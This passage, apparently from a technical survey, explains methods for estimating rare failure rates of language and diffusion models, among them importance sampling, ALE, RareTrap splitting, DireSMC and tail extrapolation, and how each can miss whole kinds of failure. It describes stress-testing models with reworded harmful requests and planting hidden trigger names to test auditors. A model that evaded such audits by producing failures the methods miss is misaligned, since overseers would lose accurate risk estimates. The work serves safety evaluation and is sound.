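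Angell and colleagues build their proposal by altering the model's internal computation so that harmful answers become more common. They can adjust the strength of the change, mix in the original model's probabilities at every token, or return to the original model after the first few tokens. Once they return to the original model, every ratio is 1, so the remaining tokens add no variation to the weights. They try many settings on a tenth of the requests, choose the one closest to the ideal proposal, and use it for all the requests.

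Three conditions have to hold:

- The proposal gives some probability to every failure that the audited model can produce.
- The auditor can compute the probability of an output under both models. Changing the internal computation also requires the network's parameters.
- The judge recognises failures reliably.

With 500 to 1,000 draws per request, the estimates mostly matched direct counts from 10,000 draws, 10 to 20 times as many. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it helped most where these were rarest. But Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a direct count of zero from the comparison, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of much smaller estimates, some of which are as low as $5\times10^{-12}$.

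An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be weak evidence about the model rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Rewording one request to Llama-3.1-8B raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. To estimate the model rate, an auditor still has to average over many prompts drawn from actual use.

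### Searching over prompts

Importance sampling can also be applied to the prompts. Wu and Hilton did this with transformers of one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits. The rare event was a particular token being the model's top choice. They ran the models on 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens for which this had a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Their proposal distributions gave more weight to inputs that raised the chosen token's score.

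Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with methods that fit a distribution to the network's internal activations, or to its final scores, and extrapolate into the tail. Importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat random sampling. But importance sampling returns zero if it never finds an input that triggers the event. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

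Their ranking also depended on a correction that an auditor could not make, because it requires knowing the true probabilities. Before scoring each method, they adjusted its estimates with a curve fitted to those probabilities, which turned zeros into positive numbers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and tokens but scored the estimates without this adjustment. It found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens.

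### Combining reweighting with extrapolation

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) describes a method for measuring whether safety training has made a failure rarer. The method compares a model's token probabilities before and after the training and uses the difference to define a family of models, indexed by a number $\alpha$. The trained model is at $\alpha=-1$ and the earlier one is at $\alpha=0$. The failure becomes more common as $\alpha$ rises above 0.

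ALE first generates outputs at many values of $\alpha$ without having anyone judge them. From how far their distribution has moved from the earlier model's, it picks a value $\alpha^*$ at which failures should be common but not yet nearly certain. It then draws one batch there, has the failures labelled, and makes two estimates. One is ordinary importance sampling. The other assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate $P(\alpha)$ follows a straight line:

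$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P(\alpha^*)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\hat s},\qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(x)\,\Big|\,x\text{ is a failure}\Big].$$

The second formula needs only one batch. The slope $\hat s$ measures how fast the log-probability of each sampled failure changes with $\alpha$, averaged over the failures, and it can be computed from the token probabilities.

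In one test, an output failed if it compared two secret codes in an insecure way. At $\alpha^*=4.5$, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. If the slope were 1.6, the estimated failure rate for the trained model, 5.5 units away, would be $0.121\times e^{-8.8}$, or about 1.8 in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 2.4.

Of the 41 extrapolated rates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. On short pieces of code, the typical error was a factor of 1.36. Importance sampling with a carefully chosen proposal had a lower typical error, a factor of 1.19, but needed about four times as many labelled outputs. ALE requires full token probabilities from both versions of the model, and the safety training must have changed how often the failure occurs. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on only one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short code for fixed prompts.

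### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

Splitting needs a severity score that shows how close an output comes to being a failure. Choose rising thresholds, with the last one marking the failure itself, and let $E_k$ be the event that the score passes threshold $k$. Passing a higher threshold implies passing all the lower ones, so

$$P(E_m)=P(E_1)\,P(E_2\mid E_1)\cdots P(E_m\mid E_{m-1}).$$

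The procedure splits a probability of one in a million into a product of six factors of one tenth. It starts with perhaps 1,000 random cases and sets the first threshold so that 100 of them pass. A Markov chain then makes small random changes to copies of these 100 until there are again 1,000 cases, rejecting any change that would take a case back below the threshold. The procedure sets the next threshold so that 100 of the new set pass, and repeats. Six levels take about 5,500 evaluations. If the cases at each level were independent, the relative standard error would be 23%, and direct sampling would need more than 18 million evaluations to match it. The true error is larger because many of the cases began as copies of the same earlier case and are therefore related.

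*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a version that needs only a model's responses. Small changes are hard to define for text, so RareTrap represents each prompt by 200 random numbers, which the chain can change slightly, and uses a second, smaller model's vocabulary to turn them into 40 tokens. The severity score can be the length of the response, with 20,000 tokens as the failure threshold, or a measure of how repetitive the response is.

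With 3,700 evaluations, RareTrap estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing a 20,000-token response. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was 1 in 76. Eshra and colleagues stress that these are not deployment rates. The prompts are token strings generated by the procedure, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Changing the smaller model changes the distribution of prompts, which can change the estimate by up to a factor of 100. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

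Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times in each of four settings and compared the average with a direct count. The average fell inside the count's 95% interval in all four settings. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu's chain changes activations instead of text. These are the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token. The severity score is how far the target token scores above or below the highest-scoring alternative. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, their method estimated probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$. When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat the best earlier activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the earlier method did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who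 worries more about missing a catastrophe than about raising a false alarm might reasonably prefer the earlier method.

Idealised splitting gives unbiased estimates for the distribution its chain explores. Here, that distribution is fitted to the activations of ordinary prompts, and its tails may not match those of the real distribution. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates, for hexadecimal strings, to this mismatch.

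### Rare outputs of diffusion models

Diffusion models allow a combination of both ideas, because they build each sample in many small random steps. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, call their method DireSMC. It removes noise from about a thousand samples in parallel and pushes each one slightly towards the rare event at every step. Let $P$ be the probability density of a step under the ordinary sampler and $Q$ its density with the push. In the simplest version, the estimate is

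$$\hat r=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N h(x_0^n)\prod_{k=1}^K\frac{P(x_{k-1}^n\mid x_k^n)}{Q(x_{k-1}^n\mid x_k^n)}.$$

The product would vary enormously over hundreds of steps, so DireSMC copies promising samples and drops unpromising ones along the way, much as splitting does, and adjusts the weights to account for this.

Their main theorem is that the estimate's expected value is exactly the rate at which the ordinary sampler produces the event, for any number of samples and steps and however poor the push. This expected value approaches the data rate only if the network has learned the exact score and the steps become ever finer. Like a direct count of outputs, DireSMC therefore measures the model rate, including any error in the sampler's mode weights.

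The formula also requires a sampler that takes random steps. A deterministic sampler has no density $P$ to put into the ratio, so an auditor would have to switch to a random one, which may have different mode weights.

Subedi and colleagues tested DireSMC on a diffusion model that imitates a climate simulation. They estimated the probability of a July in the Pacific Northwest that is extremely hot and extremely dry, and compared the results with about ten million ordinary samples.

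| Probability from ordinary sampling | DireSMC estimate divided by it | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0031 | 0.97 | 9 times |
| 0.00021 | 0.99 | 47 times |
| 0.000014 | 1.04 | 1,413 times |

The saving grows as the event becomes rarer. In a simpler test with a known answer, the bias from taking a limited number of steps, as with DDIM and the two peaks, also grew as the event became rarer. The climate event also suits the method because average temperature and humidity are smooth functions of the sample, so there is always a direction in which to push it. An auditor estimating the rate of fraudulent letters would need a classifier whose score rises gradually as a letter becomes more fraudulent.

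### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability of failure $r_c$ on each of a few hundred test prompts. The highest probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, and the method extrapolates that growth to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

They convert each probability into a score, $\psi_c=-\log(-\log r_c)$, which rises with $r_c$. For many distributions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls along a straight line:

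$$\log P(\psi_c>\psi)\approx a\psi+b,\qquad a<0.$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of failure that only 1 prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting the share to $1/n$ and solving gives

$$-\log Q(n)\approx e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, 1 in 100 has a probability of failure above $10^{-6}$ and 1 in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in $n$ then reduces $-\log Q$ by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the next two tenfold increases each reduce it by another third, it reaches 4.1. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore a 1.7% chance of failure, although no test prompt had a chance above about 1 in 10,000.

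Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models with prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

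Most of these experiments replaced $r_c$, the probability of any harmful answer to a prompt, with the probability of one particular harmful text, which can be computed in a single run of the model. Importance sampling could estimate $r_c$ itself. The forecast also assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The failure probability on the worst prompt is also different from the model's overall failure rate. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one failure among $n$ prompts, $1-\prod_i(1-r_{c_i})$, by drawing probabilities from the test results and adding the extrapolated tail.

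Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast without fitting a curve. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts with $r_c\le\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts has $r_c>\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. This worked well when they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request probably ended up on both sides of the split, which makes the test easier than real deployment. Without a fitted curve, the method also cannot predict a probability above the highest one measured on the test prompts.

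### When failures come in separate kinds

Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, with no intermediate cases. Type A has a rate of $4\times10^{-5}$ and type B a rate of $6\times10^{-5}$, so the model fails 1 time in 10,000. An auditor uses a proposal distribution that produces type A in 40% of its draws and never produces type B.

Of 1,000 draws, about 400 are type A failures, each with an importance weight of 0.0001. The estimated rate is 4 in 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 3.7 to 4.3. The true rate is two and a half times as high, and more draws only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Nothing in the sample reveals the error. The weights are even, so the usual measures of effective sample size look excellent.

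This proposal breaks the rule that every failure must be possible under the proposal. The standard remedy is to draw some of the samples from the audited model. If one draw in ten comes from that model, the estimator is unbiased, but the expected number of type B failures in 1,000 draws is $100\times6\times10^{-5}=0.006$.

| Type B failures among the 1,000 draws | Chance | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
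| None | 99.4% | about 0.00004 |
| One | 0.6% | about 0.01 |

A type B failure has a weight of 10, since the combined proposal produces it a tenth as often as the model does. One such failure adds $10/1{,}000=0.01$ to the estimate, making it about 100 times too high. The average over both rows is the true rate of 0.0001, so the estimator is unbiased, as expected. But an auditor who runs it once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low. Even in 100 separate runs, there is a 55% chance that type B never appears.

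Angell and colleagues mix the original and modified models at every token. This also makes every failure possible, but it may guarantee an even lower minimum rate for each one. If the original model has a share of 0.1 at each token and the modified model avoids type B at ten of them, the proposal could produce type B at only $10^{-10}$ of the original model's rate.

Reichherzer and colleagues found such failures in practice. One of their tasks was to write a function that reads a data file safely. The table shows three stages of the same safety training, from earliest to latest. The third column gives the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the failures that ALE sampled.

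| Training step | Rate by direct count (number of failures) | Share also in ALE's sample | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct count | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0043 (25) | 96% | 1.37 | 1.47 |
| 8 | 0.00010 (5) | 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.00008 (8) | 12% | 0.04 | 0.12 |

By steps 8 and 9, every failure in the direct counts was a program that loaded the file the safe way but did not catch an error that the benchmark's security test provokes. ALE's sample contained few or none of these programs. The reweighted estimate was 24 times too low at step 9. At step 8 it was 11 times too high, because the sample included one rare failure with a very large weight, as in the second row of the previous table.

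On another task, the reweighted estimate was 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran from 50 to 122 times too low, so it excluded the correct rate. In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues moved the proposal further from the audited model. The typical error stayed at a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low because the new sample did not include the one text that had supplied 99% of an earlier estimate.

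Extrapolation along $\alpha$ did better on most of these cases, but its estimate was still 8 times too low at step 9. It estimates the slope from the failures in its sample, and a different kind of failure may not have a similar slope.

Splitting methods can also miss a whole kind of failure. The chain rejects any change that lowers the severity score below the current threshold. If every path of small changes from type A to type B passes through harmless outputs, the chain cannot cross, much as Langevin sampling stays in the mode where it started. Type B can then enter the sample only through the initial random cases. Suppose 1 initial case in 10,000 lies on the type B side and 60% of those are failures, which matches the rate of $6\times10^{-5}$. A run with 1,000 initial cases has a 90% chance of containing none from the type B side, in which case it estimates only the rate of type A. DireSMC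 can have the same problem if its push leads only towards type A.

Tail extrapolation assumes that unseen failures follow the same trend as those in the test. In the earlier example, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts was a 1.7% chance of failure. Suppose that 1 prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including no prompt with the phrase, in which case the ten highest scores do not reflect its effect. But there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 100,000 deployment prompts contains it.

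### Checking an estimate

The most direct way to catch a missed kind of failure is to sample from different proposals. In the example, suppose an auditor found a second proposal that produces type B in 40% of its draws. The auditor could take 500 draws from each proposal and compute every weight against the combined proposal. The sample would contain about 200 failures of each type, and the estimate would be 0.0001 with a relative standard error of 4%. The proposals should come from different techniques, because variants of one technique may all favour the same failures. People should also read a sample of the failures and sort them into kinds. If a new proposal keeps producing new kinds, the earlier estimate was too low.

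Splitting methods need many independent runs, each starting from fresh initial cases. In the example above, where each run has a 90% chance of missing type B, five runs have a 61% chance of all missing it. In that case, their estimates would be close to each other but wrong. The auditor would need 30 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one case from the type B side.

Comparing the method's estimates with direct counts at higher rates can reveal errors in the code or the probability calculations. The auditor might choose prompts or an earlier version of the model with a failure rate near 1 in 1,000, so that 100,000 outputs contain about 100 failures. But passing this check does not show that the method works at lower rates. In the file-reading task, both of ALE's estimates were within a factor of 1.5 at step 6 and badly wrong at step 9. Safety training may remove the common kind of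 failure and leave a different kind, which the method may miss.

Planted failures test whether a method can find failures its users don't know about. A developer could train a copy of the model to mention a fictitious chess tournament whenever a prompt contains one of ten invented names, then put each name into 1 of every 50,000 test prompts. Trying each name directly would confirm that the model responds to it reliably, so that each planted failure has a known rate of about 1 in 50,000. A separate team would then look for odd behaviour without knowing the names. If the team found only four of the ten, its estimates for real failures would probably be too low. Finding all ten would be weaker evidence about real failures, because their triggers may be less obvious.

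Some of the budget should also go to ordinary random outputs from the audited model. In the example of types A and B, 50,000 random outputs would have a 95% chance of including a type B failure, whereas the combined proposal with one direct draw in ten would need 500,000 draws for the same chance. If no new kind of failure appears in $N$ random outputs, the $3/N$ rule gives an upper limit on the combined rate of all kinds the other method missed, provided that the judge would have recognised them. With 50,000 outputs, the limit is 6 in 100,000. An auditor whose importance sampling gave 4 in 100,000 could then report a rate between about 4 and 10 in 100,000. This range is less precise than the original interval but includes the true value.

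### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on what the auditor can see of the model. The third column gives the range in which researchers have compared each method with direct counts or reported results. Performance outside that range is uncertain.

| What the auditor has | Method | Range of rates | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Direct counting | Above about 1 in 100,000 with ten million outputs | A judge with few false alarms |
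| Outputs only, and free choice of prompts | Splitting, as in Eshra and colleagues | Down to about 1 in 4,000 | A graded severity score and a realistic distribution of prompts |
| The network's parameters | Importance sampling, as in Angell and colleagues | Down to about 1 in 10,000 per prompt | A proposal that reaches every kind of failure |
| Token probabilities before and after safety training | Reichherzer and colleagues' ALE | Down to a few in 100,000 | Training that changed the failure rate |
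| Activations, for a single output token | Splitting, as in Parulekar and Liu | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, in very small models | A good fit to the tails of the activations |
| A diffusion model's score and a random sampler | Subedi and colleagues' DireSMC | 1 in 300 to 1 in 70,000 | A smooth measure of closeness to the event |
| Failure probabilities for 100 to 1,000 prompts | Tail extrapolation, as in Jones and colleagues | The worst of up to 90,000 prompts | Unseen failures that follow the trend of the test |

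An outside auditor of a commercial chat model usually sees only its outputs. Fraud, unlike response length, has no ready-made severity score. The auditor could ask a judge model to rate each letter from 0 to 100, but splitting would find the letters the judge rates highly, including any harmless ones it misjudges. Splitting would also need a distribution of prompts that resembles real use and still allows small changes, and RareTrap's invented strings do not provide one. If the rate is too low to count directly, the auditor can report an upper limit but needs the developer's cooperation to estimate the rate itself.
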